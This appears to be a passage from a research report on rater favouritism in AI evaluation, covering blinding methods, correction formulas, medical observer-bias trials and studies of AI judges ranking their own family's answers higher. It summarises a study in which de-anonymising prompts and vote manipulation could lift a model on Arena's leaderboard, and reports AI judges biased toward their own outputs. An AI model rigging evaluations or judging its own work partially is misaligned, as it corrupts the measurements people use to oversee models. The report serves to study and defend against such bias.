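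Raters of AI outputs are probably closer to the second group, but spotting AI text doesn't help them when every output comes from an AI model. They would have to tell one model from another, and there is very little evidence on how well people do that. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* reports that the researchers behind the 97.1% classifier tried it themselves and were right 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models, where guessing would give 50%. It doesn't say how many texts they read. In-house raters could well do better, since some of them read one model's outputs all day and know the guidelines behind its refusals.

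Raters may also recognise a model from a batch of outputs when they could not recognise it from any single one. Even one-word answers can be enough. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports a test in which ten models were queried under code names and their one-word answers were compared with known profiles. All ten were identified with at least 93 questions, each asked twice, and eight were identified with the best 20 questions. A rater can collect clues in the same way if every answer from one model carries the same code, such as "Model X". Giving each output a new code prevents this.

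### Blinding in practice

The best-known blind comparison of AI models is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena reveals the models' names immediately after each vote, which can help regular voters learn the models' styles.

Visitors can also write prompts that reveal which model is answering. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities found that the prompt "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time. Because Arena discards votes when a reply names its model, the researchers also trained simple detectors on word counts, which identified a target model with over 95% accuracy when the prompts were well chosen. In a simulation, 696 dishonest votes were enough to lift a Gemini model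 from second place to first. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no actual attempt, and it has since added defences. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), another team asked the anonymous models who they were and traced 64 unreleased ones to ten providers.

The experts who graded work for OpenAI's *GDPval* could not choose the prompts, and OpenAI removed model names from the filenames. OpenAI did not change the outputs' style or content, and it acknowledges in a footnote that the experts may have been able to infer the origin. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The experts count as in-house raters because OpenAI recruited them, yet they ranked Claude Opus 4.1 above every OpenAI model. This result rules out only favouritism strong enough to put an OpenAI model first.

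Newer studies remove more identifying information. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses GDPval's tasks with an AI judge, passes all the work through one program that extracts the content and masks its source. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientific requests, the researchers also withheld the price per token (roughly, a word fragment), because prices can identify a company. They acknowledge that the writing style is still visible. For human evaluators, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes unusually thorough precautions. Each transcript had a random code and a standard layout, and the evaluators did not know the hypothesis or which transcripts belonged together.

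Such precautions can't work if raters have already seen the answers with the names attached. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 volunteers each put the same 62 questions to ten models through the models' own websites. They saved the replies and later compared them with expert answers in spreadsheets that hid the models' names. Aledhari and colleagues call this blinded, but each volunteer had already seen 62 replies from each model on its own website, and most used language models at least 40 times a week. Some must have remembered particular replies, and the others had had plenty of practice with each model's style. The main text reports no check on whether the volunteers recognised the models.

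None of the volunteers had a disclosed tie to a developer, so loyalty to an employer is unlikely to have affected the grades, but the models' reputations could have. Claude and Gemini deviated from the expert answers by 47% and 49%, and the other eight models by 78% to 81%. ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot both ran GPT-5.2, and their scores differed by only half a percentage point. This is evidence against a large effect of brand names, but the volunteers may have thought equally well of both. Having one group collect the answers and another grade them would have removed this uncertainty.

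### The cost of disguising style

Researchers can also try to make the outputs themselves look alike. Sun and colleagues made several such changes and measured how well a classifier could still identify which model wrote each output. They tested the first two changes on four small open models, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the others on the five chatbots.

| Change to the outputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
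|---|---|---|
| Plain text without formatting | 96.3% | 91.4% |
| One paragraph of at most 100 words | 96.3% | 93.0% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 97.8% | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 97.8% | 58.1% |

Only the summary hid much of the text's origin. But the researchers trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts, so the last three results measure how much identifying information remained. A person who knows only a model's original style may recognise less of it. Matching the lengths of replies also removes a clue. In the Arena research, a detector using only word count separated one model's replies from the rest 67% to 78% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A detector that counted which words appeared did so 92% to 96% of the time, so much of the style would survive length matching.

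These changes also alter the quality that raters are supposed to grade. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) asked models for concise plain text to reduce stylistic bias, and acknowledged that this might affect how they expressed their answers. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Converting the outputs to plain text would have removed a clue to Claude's identity, but also one of its strengths.

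A model that paraphrases the answers may also fix a clumsy explanation, drop a warning or introduce an error. It adds its own style, which may resemble one developer's more than another's. Cutting a long answer to match a short one removes material the user might have wanted. A researcher could instead select pairs of answers that are already similar in length, but would then leave out the prompts on which the models differ most.

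When the open and blind conditions use the same edited texts, quality is the same in both, so the difference in scores is a fair measure of the label's effect. But that effect may be larger for the edited texts than for the originals, because raters who can learn less from a text have more reason to rely on the label.

### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check how well the disguise worked by asking raters where they think each output came from. Medical researchers do this in drug trials, where they ask patients whether they received the drug or the placebo. One common measure is the Bang index, which the statistician Heejung Bang and two colleagues proposed in 2004. For each group of patients it equals

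(correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know".

The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone is wrong.

A poetry experiment shows why the index is calculated separately for each group. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers each judged three poems by established poets and three by a language model. They called 81 of the 150 human poems human, which gives an index of (81 − 69) ÷ 150 = 0.08. They called 78 of the 150 model poems human, which gives (72 − 78) ÷ 150 = −0.04. Readers leaned slightly towards "human" in both groups, so the index for the human poems alone overstates their ability to recognise them. The average of the two indices is only 0.02.

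Many medical researchers distrust guess tests, because patients who feel better tend to guess that they received the drug. If the drug works, these guesses will often be right even if the blinding succeeded. Partly because of such doubts, the 2010 version of CONSORT, the main set of guidelines for reporting trials, dropped the item on testing the success of blinding.

Guesses about AI outputs have the same weakness. Suppose in-house raters can't recognise any model, but guess "ours" whenever they like an output. If they like 60% of their own developer's outputs and 40% of the rival's, they will guess correctly 60% of the time for both. The average index is then 0.2, although nobody recognised anything. The guesses would look the same if raters recognised their own developer's outputs and liked them for that reason.

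In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants distinguished therapists' answers from language models' at rates well above chance, and how well they did so had no statistically significant relation to their ratings. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether recognising the source affects ratings, because people who recognise it may differ in other ways from those who don't.

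A better test would use two similar groups of raters, one that only grades outputs and one that only guesses their origin. The groups would be separate because asking graders about origin might prompt them to look for clues. The guessers would see outputs that were equally good by a reference standard, so they could not use quality to guess.

### Correcting for partial blinding

With a sound guess test, a researcher can correct the estimated label effect. Let c be the share of unlabelled outputs whose origin raters identify correctly and w the share they misidentify. Then

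k = c − w,

which is the Bang index averaged over the two developers. Suppose that raters add e points when they believe that an output is their own developer's and take off x points when they believe that it is the rival's. The full label effect L is e + x. In blind grading, their beliefs change the average grades by

own developer's outputs: c·e − w·x

rival's outputs: w·e − c·x.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (c − w)(e + x), or k·L. The open gap is still true quality plus shared taste plus the label effect, Q + T + L, but the blind gap is now Q + T + k·L. The difference between them is (1 − k)·L, so

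L = (open gap − blind gap) ÷ (1 − k).

In the essay prize, the jurors recognised a third of the anonymous essays and never guessed wrongly, which lowered the measured bias from 3 marks to 2. Here k is 1/3, and dividing 2 by 2/3 recovers the 3 marks. In a hypothetical AI test, raters identify the source of 50% of the unlabelled outputs correctly and 20% wrongly, and have no idea about the rest, so k is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the open gap is 0.60 points and the blind gap 0.46, the label effect is (0.60 − 0.46) ÷ 0.7 = 0.20 points.

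Chance errors grow by the same factor as the estimate. The last column below gives the increase in the number of grades needed to restore the original precision if k were known exactly.

| Correct and wrong guesses | k | Multiply the difference by | Grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 times as many |
| 65% and 35% | 0.30 | 1.4 | 2 times |
| 80% and 20% | 0.60 | 2.5 | 6 times |
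| 98% and 2% | 0.96 | 25 | 625 times |

The Carnegie Mellon researchers' own attempts roughly match the second row, where the correction is manageable. The last row is close to what Desai and colleagues found for the best language models on texts from the three largest developers. If an AI judge used this ability while grading, a blind comparison would be almost worthless.

The formula assumes that a rater who guesses an origin reacts as strongly as one who sees it on a label. If guesses influence raters less than labels do, k overstates the leak and the corrected effect is too large. It helps to ask raters how sure they are and weight their guesses accordingly. A rater who is 80% sure of the right developer and 20% sure of the wrong one would then contribute 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to k instead of 1. The formula also assumes that raters treat unrecognised outputs from both developers alike, and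 that about the same share of each developer's outputs goes unrecognised.

A more serious problem arises if the most loyal raters are also the best at recognising their developer's work. Suppose that half the raters recognise every output and have a label effect of 0.4, while the other half recognise none and have a label effect of zero. The average label effect is 0.2. But the loyal half favour their developer just as much without labels, so the open and blind gaps are identical and the estimate is zero, which dividing by 1 − k cannot correct.

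### False labels

Researchers can assign developer labels at random instead of hiding them. Some raters see an output under their own developer's name and others see the same output under the rival's, regardless of who produced it. The Australian trial randomised the names on CVs, and Haverals and Martin randomised the labels on literary passages.

Take the invented developer from the comparison of favouritism and penalties, whose raters add 0.2 points for their own label and take off 0.1 for the rival's. With random labels, the average grades would be:

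| Actual origin | Labelled as own developer's | Labelled as rival's | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own developer | 5.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Rival | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Each row compares the same outputs under two names, so differences in quality and shared taste can't affect the result. They appear in the columns, where the developer's own outputs score 0.3 points higher under either label. As in any open grading, part of the label effect may come from what raters know about each developer's record.

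False labels work only if raters believe them. If raters recognise the true origin of 20% of the outputs and ignore the label on those, the measured effect falls from 0.3 to 0.24. Recognition is probably a smaller problem here than in blind grading, because a rater with a vague hunch also has an explicit label to weigh against it. But a reply in which Grok calls itself Grok can't pass for Claude's, and a researcher who drops such replies no longer has a representative sample.

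The method also requires researchers to deceive the raters, who may be the developer's own employees. Researchers can explain the deception afterwards, but raters who hear about it, directly or from colleagues, may doubt every label in the next study. Researchers can avoid the deception by announcing that a fifth of the labels are wrong. If raters are then 80% sure of each label and adjust their grades in proportion, the measured effect will be (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.18 points, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the 0.3. This estimate is less precise and relies on a further assumption about how raters respond to doubt.

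Developers also can't safely use the experiment's grades to train a model or decide on a release, because the false labels distort them. The experiment therefore has to run separately from ordinary grading, and raters may behave differently in the two settings.

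## What has been measured in human raters of AI output?

A direct test of whether a developer's raters favour its models would vary both who employs the raters and whether they can see which developer's model produced each output. Searches found no published experiment that does this, though a developer may have run one privately. Published work covers parts of the question: some experiments measure how a label changes people's ratings, and one check by OpenAI compares people who supplied a model's training data with people who did not.

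### Human and AI labels

In the most common experiment, researchers tell some people that a human wrote a text and others that an AI model wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. Ratings fell when people believed an AI model had written or helped write the text. The average fall was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where one of the paper's researchers works.

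Other studies range from a large effect to none. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on rephrased, summarised and persuasive texts. Raters could not tell human from AI writing without labels, but with labels they favoured the "human" texts by a preference score of over 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. *Human or machine?*, a study of translation, found that attributing a translation to an AI lowered its quality score by 0.65 standard deviations. Of the people who saw swapped labels, 86.67% judged the human translation worse, but that group may have had only 30 people.

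*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* compared 383 readers who saw an AI label with 391 who saw no source. Those who saw the label rated the texts 0.14 standard deviations lower for trustworthiness. The differences in interest, understanding and two other ratings were smaller, and none of the five differences was statistically significant.

Todasco and Cesare also found that the author label had no clear effect on ratings of short stories, and their data suggest two reasons. Some readers barely noticed the label, since 14% could not recall it after reading. The label also raised some readers' ratings and lowered others', depending on their attitude to AI, so the effects largely cancelled out. Similarly, in a pool that mixes raters from rival developers, the average label effect could be close to zero even if every rater favoured their own employer's model.

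These experiments show that a label can change the rating of an identical text, but the label "AI-generated" doesn't identify a developer. An equal penalty on all AI writing wouldn't change the gap between two competing models. It would matter more in a comparison with human work, such as *GDPval*, if the graders recognised which work came from a model.

### Expectations about a model

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came closer to testing a developer's name. They introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults either as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before using the chatbot, people who were told it was American rated it 0.26 standard deviations higher on human-like trust, which covers good intentions and integrity. The two groups rated its competence equally.

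The participants then debated a controversial topic with the chatbot for three rounds. Afterwards, their ratings of its objectivity did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two names, and it had changed their minds about equally under either name. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who misremembered the model's name or country, so forgotten labels can't explain this. But the study was too small to reliably detect effects much below 0.28 standard deviations. The participants also had no history with either invented company and no job that depended on its success. If the early difference in trust carries over to grading, a developer's name might affect grades for honesty more than grades for competence, but nobody has tested that.

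Claims about a model's ability can also influence ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models. Participants first read a page with the model's supposed name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model from the same family for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Participants' ratings before using the model were as follows.

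| The page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| The actual model | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A weaker model | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close after everyone used the model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

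The remaining gap probably understates the effect of the description. The strongest model in each family could not be described as stronger than it was, and the weakest could not be described as weaker, so people who read an overstated description were, on average, using weaker models than people who read an understated one. GPT-5's scores for the quality of the finished work rose with the model's real strength and showed no significant relation to the description.

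This is good evidence that expectations can persist through three tasks that contradict them, but not that people favour a developer, because the true and false descriptions always named models from the same developer. The participants were also rating a model in general, whereas a rater usually grades one output at a time. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments closer to that task, with 1,260 participants in total. Higher expectations led people to rate suggestions of equal quality more favourably.

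An in-house rater could have high expectations of the employer's model without any loyalty to the company, perhaps from reading its launch announcements. In open grading, those expectations would be part of the label effect. A study could measure raters' expectations before grading and estimate how much of the label effect they explain.

### Did InstructGPT only please its own labellers?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) provides the best evidence on shared training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers and rank outputs for InstructGPT. The same contractors carried out the main evaluations, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. One possible explanation was that InstructGPT had learned the personal tastes of its graders.

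Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group of labellers from the same vendors. The new labellers supplied no training data and did not take the screening test that the first group had passed. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did.

Another test used only the original labellers, whom the researchers divided into five groups. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups and had it predict the choices of the fifth, then repeated this with each group left out in turn. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. Only a small part of what the reward models learned was therefore specific to particular labellers.

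Together, the results make it unlikely that InstructGPT's success depended on the quirks of 40 people. They don't show how much taste the two groups had in common. If T is the extra credit that the original labellers gave InstructGPT because of shared taste, and U is the extra credit that the new labellers gave it for the same reason, the leads they reported were

original labellers: Q + T

new labellers: Q + U.

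Similar leads mean that T and U are about equal, but both could be large. The new labellers came from the same vendors and worked for OpenAI, so both groups count as in-house raters. People with no connection to the project might have graded differently.

The check can't detect favouritism towards an employer, because OpenAI had made both InstructGPT and GPT-3. A labeller loyal to OpenAI had no reason to prefer either. The check also didn't compare grades given with and without the models' names, so it can't measure a label effect.

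InstructGPT would still have won easily if shared taste had accounted for 10 of the 85 percentage points, but an effect of that size could decide a comparison between two closely matched models.

The new labellers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original labellers. Screening evidently had not made the original group more uniform, but agreement within a group is not evidence against shared taste.

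Later work has mostly discussed shared taste without measuring it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that private evaluators, such as Scale AI, can bias their results if the same annotators create training data and grade models, because the annotators may subconsciously favour outputs that match their expectations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges favour their own models' answers when the names are hidden, but that doesn't establish that people do.

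*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) compared internal and external annotators who produced conversations for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Internal annotators did most of the reviewing, and the researchers acknowledge that these reviewers may have preferred their own conversations. Of the external conversations they rejected, 74% had at least one automated comment about a failure to follow the instructions, but so did 60% of those they accepted, so the comments explain only part of their decisions. The external annotators earned a fee per conversation and the internal ones an hourly wage, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have isolated the effect of employment.

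### What developers and researchers disclose about graders

To judge the risk of favouritism in a published result, readers need to know who rated the outputs and what the raters could see. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that large AI companies typically don't report whether the same people do safety labelling and preference ranking, how tasks are assigned, or what raters have worked on before, which might include a rival's projects.

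Developers disclose some details about their raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions both internal and external panels for its weapons-related tests, and OpenAI states that *GDPval*'s experts graded outputs without seeing the models' names. Comparing internal and external panels would provide evidence about favouritism, but only if both scored the same outputs and the developer published their scores separately.

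Some smaller studies describe their graders in more detail. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video-generating models, four experts and three external annotators cast 2,696 votes. The researchers acknowledge a risk of unconscious bias among the experts and note that the external annotators cast 61.1% of the votes, but this would only partly offset any bias. If bias raised a favoured model's win rate among the experts by 10 percentage points, and both groups voted on a similar mix of videos, the pooled win rate would still be about 4 points too high. Comparing the two groups' votes on the same pairs would show whether they differed.

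*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of how to calibrate the judgments of AI models, went further in separating its researchers from its graders. All 46 graders were external contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. A separate team recruited them and handled all contact with them behind an information barrier. That team could exclude graders for reasons such as failed attention checks, but not based on the measures being tested. It excluded one person, and including that person would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. The barrier limits pressure from the researchers, but they wrote the questions and guidelines, so their ideas of a good answer could still have influenced the graders.

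### What medical trials show about assessors with a stake

Medicine provides a better measurement of how much open assessment can distort results. In some clinical trials, two sets of assessors judge the same patients, and only one set knows who received the new treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The assessors gave yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a wound had healed, and most of these required considerable judgment.

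Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated each trial's odds ratio twice, once from the blinded verdicts and once from the unblinded ones. This ratio is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds with the comparison treatment, so a lower number makes the new treatment look better. On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which they call an exaggeration of 36%. At that average, a treatment with a blinded odds ratio of 0.80 would have an unblinded one of about 0.51.

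The total number of failures shows what happened:

| Patients received | Failures, blinded | Failures, unblinded | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% |
| The comparison treatment | 686 | 563 | 18% |

Unblinded assessors were more lenient with all patients, especially those on the new treatment. If they had been equally lenient with everyone, both numbers would have fallen by the same proportion.

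In the typical trial, the blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and changing the unblinded verdict for 3% of patients would have removed the bias. A developer's raters could therefore agree with outside raters on most outputs and still be substantially biased.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also tested whether bias increased with an assessor's involvement in the trial, which they used as a rough measure of personal preference for the new treatment. They found no significant association. This is the result most relevant to employment, and it doesn't support the idea that closer ties produce more bias. But it is weak evidence against that idea, because there were only 21 trials and their results varied enormously. In six of them, the unblinded assessors were no more optimistic than the blinded ones.

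A companion review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials*, covers outcomes measured on rating scales, which are closer to the grades given to AI outputs. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors increased the apparent benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, or 68% of the effect that blinded assessors found. The confidence interval for the percentage is very wide, from 14% to 230%. If grades on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, the same bias would be about 0.28 points. This is only a rough guide to how biased human raters of AI output might be, because they have different incentives and grade different material.

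Some larger studies found that blinding made little or no difference overall. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* analysed 858 trials and found that estimates of harm were the same on average whether or not assessors were blinded, even for subjective outcomes. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect when studies combine objective and subjective outcomes, but a clear exaggeration for subjective outcomes alone.

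The study of harms compared different trials, so other differences between them could have hidden a bias. Hróbjartsson points out in the companion review that trials described as double-blind may have larger samples and better methods overall. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, rates the evidence that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits as moderate-certainty when it comes from blinded and unblinded assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes within the same trial, and as low-certainty when it comes from comparing trials.

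## What do AI judges show about preference for one's own family?

Experiments comparing grades given with and without names exist for AI judges, but nobody has published one for human raters. A language model can grade its own answers and its rivals' thousands of times under both conditions, and do so cheaply. It has no salary or shares at stake, so any preference for its own family must come from its training or from what it infers about its identity. AI judges are therefore well suited to studying shared taste but poorly suited to studying loyalty to an employer.

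### Eight models and 620 medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues at Stanford ran such a study for *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, using 620 questions that practising American doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered every question and then served as judges. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question in random order and without names, scored them on five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked them from first to eighth. The researchers instructed the judges not to work out which model had written each answer.

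The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and compares judges:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

If the other judges place an answer third on average and its own judge places it first, the bias is +2. The quality of the answer cancels out because all eight judges, like those on a sports panel, read the same text. Using ranks also removes the effect of a judge's general generosity, since a judge can't move every answer up.

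All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Model | Average rank from all judges | Rivals' answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
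| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

Counting wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer almost every time, but the other judges also put that answer near the top, so its bias is below average. Qwen 3.8 27B usually put its own answer near the bottom, though slightly higher than the other judges did. Raw scores can also mislead. On a 5-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, probably because it was strict with every answer, yet it ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than they did.

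Random error could account for some of the smaller figures. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will rank its own answer 4.5 on average, the middle of the list. For the Qwen models, whose answers were the weakest, a middle rank would look like favouritism. But random error can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked the same answers at about 4.7.

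Judges given no scoring criteria still showed a bias of 1.26 positions when they ranked the answers to 100 of the questions, so the bias did not depend on the criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models judged one another's conversations with simulated patients.

### What changes when the names appear

For 200 of the questions, the judges repeated the task with the model's name on every answer. Their bias towards their own family fell from 1.24 positions to 1.15, a change of −0.094 (confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), whereas it should have grown if names had triggered favouritism. The bias fell for seven of the eight judges, but only Claude Opus 5's change is statistically significant by itself after correcting for the number of tests.

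The comparison already excludes true quality, so the blind bias is T + k·L and the open bias is T + L, where T is shared taste, L is the label effect and k is the share of the label effect that persists without names because judges recognise the source. If judges recognise nothing, k is zero, shared taste accounts for 1.24 positions and the label effect is −0.09. Removing the names would then leave the whole bias in place. The bias may be slightly smaller with names shown because judges compensate when they see their own name, but the study did not test this.

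The calculation fails if the judges recognise nearly every answer, because even a large label effect would then be hidden. Desai and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility. However, a judge that can name the developer when asked may not do so unprompted while grading. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) separates self-recognition from self-preference because a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

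The medical study also depends on the judges recognising their own names. Ansari and colleagues describe labelling each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, but not telling the judge its own name. A judge that doesn't identify itself as GPT-5.6 Sol has no basis for treating that name as its own.

Shared taste is still the simplest explanation, because it doesn't require the judges to recognise their own work without saying so, or to know a name. A stronger test would put random names on the same answers. The judges' preference should largely follow the true author if they recognise and favour their own work, but follow the name if they respond to labels and know which name is theirs.

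### A correction for rankings

Answer Rank Bias slightly exaggerates how far judges move their own answers, because an answer can rise only if others fall. Suppose that each of the eight judges moves its own answer up by s places. The answers it overtakes move down by s places in total, which is s ÷ 7 for each of the seven rivals on average. Every answer is then s places too high in its own judge's ranking and, on average, s ÷ 7 places too low in the others'. The measure adds the two errors together:

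s + s ÷ 7 = s × 8/7.

With J judges, the factor is J ÷ (J − 1), so the reported 1.22 positions reflect a real lift of 1.22 × 7/8 = 1.07. The win rates in the table give the same result. On average, judges ranked 65.2% of rival answers below their own and 34.8% above. This puts their own answer at position 1 + 0.348 × 7 = 3.43, which is 1.07 places above the middle of the list.

The correction is small with eight judges but would be large with only a few. With two judges it would halve the figure, because the difference between two developers' raters is the sum of both groups' biases.

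*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) makes a more important correction, for differences in answer quality. Four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Qwen's judge supported its own family 16 percentage points more than it supported the others, while Yi's judge showed no such preference. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, so these figures mix bias with quality. When Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared judges, both families received 7.6 points more support from their own judge than from the others.

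Answer Rank Bias doesn't need that correction because it already keeps the answer fixed. But Awuni and colleagues' measure is inflated in the same way as Answer Rank Bias, because any extra support a judge gives one answer in a pair is taken from the other. With four judges, the inflation factor is 4/3. The factor appears in their equations, but they don't remove it from their main result, an average bias of 6.7 points. Dividing by it gives about 5 points. Another method in the paper gives estimates of 2.5 to 6.3 points for the four families, which also average about 5.

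Even 5 points can matter, because adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of language models, were typically about 1 point apart in one snapshot. However, AlpacaEval's win rates aren't directly comparable with this measure.

### Preference for relatives

No judge in Awuni and colleagues' study graded its own text, so their result concerns preference for a judge's own model family. That makes it a closer parallel than studies of self-preference to in-house raters, who grade their developer's outputs without having written them.

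The medical study contains similar evidence. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues write that this figure can't show whether a model favours its sister model, because it includes each model's ranking of its own answer. But it can be combined with the main result to give a rough estimate. Let x be how much higher an answer's own judge places it than judges from other families do, and y the same figure for the sister model's judge. If the family figure gives both judges equal weight,

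(x + y) ÷ 2 = 1.27

x − y ÷ 7 = 1.22.

The second equation subtracts y ÷ 7 because the sister model is one of the seven other judges. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 for x and 1.2 for y. Both numbers include some of the inflation from rankings, but they are close, so on average a model seems to favour its sister's answers almost as much as its own.

One possible reason is familiarity. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability each judge assigned to each token of an answer, given the preceding text. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as probable per token as text from other families. Controlling for this in a regression reduced the family preference by 61%. A judge that favours predictable text will favour models from its own family even if it doesn't recognise them. The regression doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since the same training could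 make a text both more predictable to a judge and better by its standards.

Training data can also tie a model to a judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on text written by another language model. The judge favoured these models when the text came from the judge or a closely related model.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave two small models from different families, Llama and Qwen, the same additional training data. The models then favoured their own answers over each other's by only 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the developers' own versions, which were trained on different data. The shared training may have made the models less biased towards their own answers, but it may also have given them the same preferences. If so, each would still favour both models' answers over a third model's. The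 InstructGPT check does not settle which explanation is right either.

### Studies in which labels did matter

Other experiments found that labels change AI judges' verdicts, in some cases because of a name's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write ten blog posts each and choose the best post on each topic. Claude chose its own post 46.7% of the time without names and 60% of the time with them. The other two judges also chose Claude's posts at least 54% of the time when they saw the names, so Claude's increase isn't clear evidence of favouritism. The share of the time Gemini chose its own posts fell from 45.3% without names to 11.3% with them.

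The pattern also held under false names. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, Claude chose them only 18.5% of the time, so it evidently either did not recognise its own writing or gave the name more weight. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 30 posts, but the judges seem to have all favoured the name "Claude" and disfavoured "Gemini". A bias that all the judges share equally can't affect Answer Rank Bias, because it moves an answer by the same amount in every ranking.

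Kothari and Gupta (2025), in *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs*, may also have measured reputation. They asked GPT-4o to choose between answers by its predecessor, GPT-4, and answers by small specialised models. GPT-4o showed little bias at first, but when they revealed which answers were GPT-4's and asked again, the win rate shifted by 13 points in GPT-4's favour. Kothari and Gupta call this narcissism, but they used their other judge, Claude, only in the blind condition. If Claude would also have chosen GPT-4 more often after seeing which answers were GPT-4's, the shift would not be due to self-preference. Being asked a second time may also have prompted GPT-4o to change its verdict.

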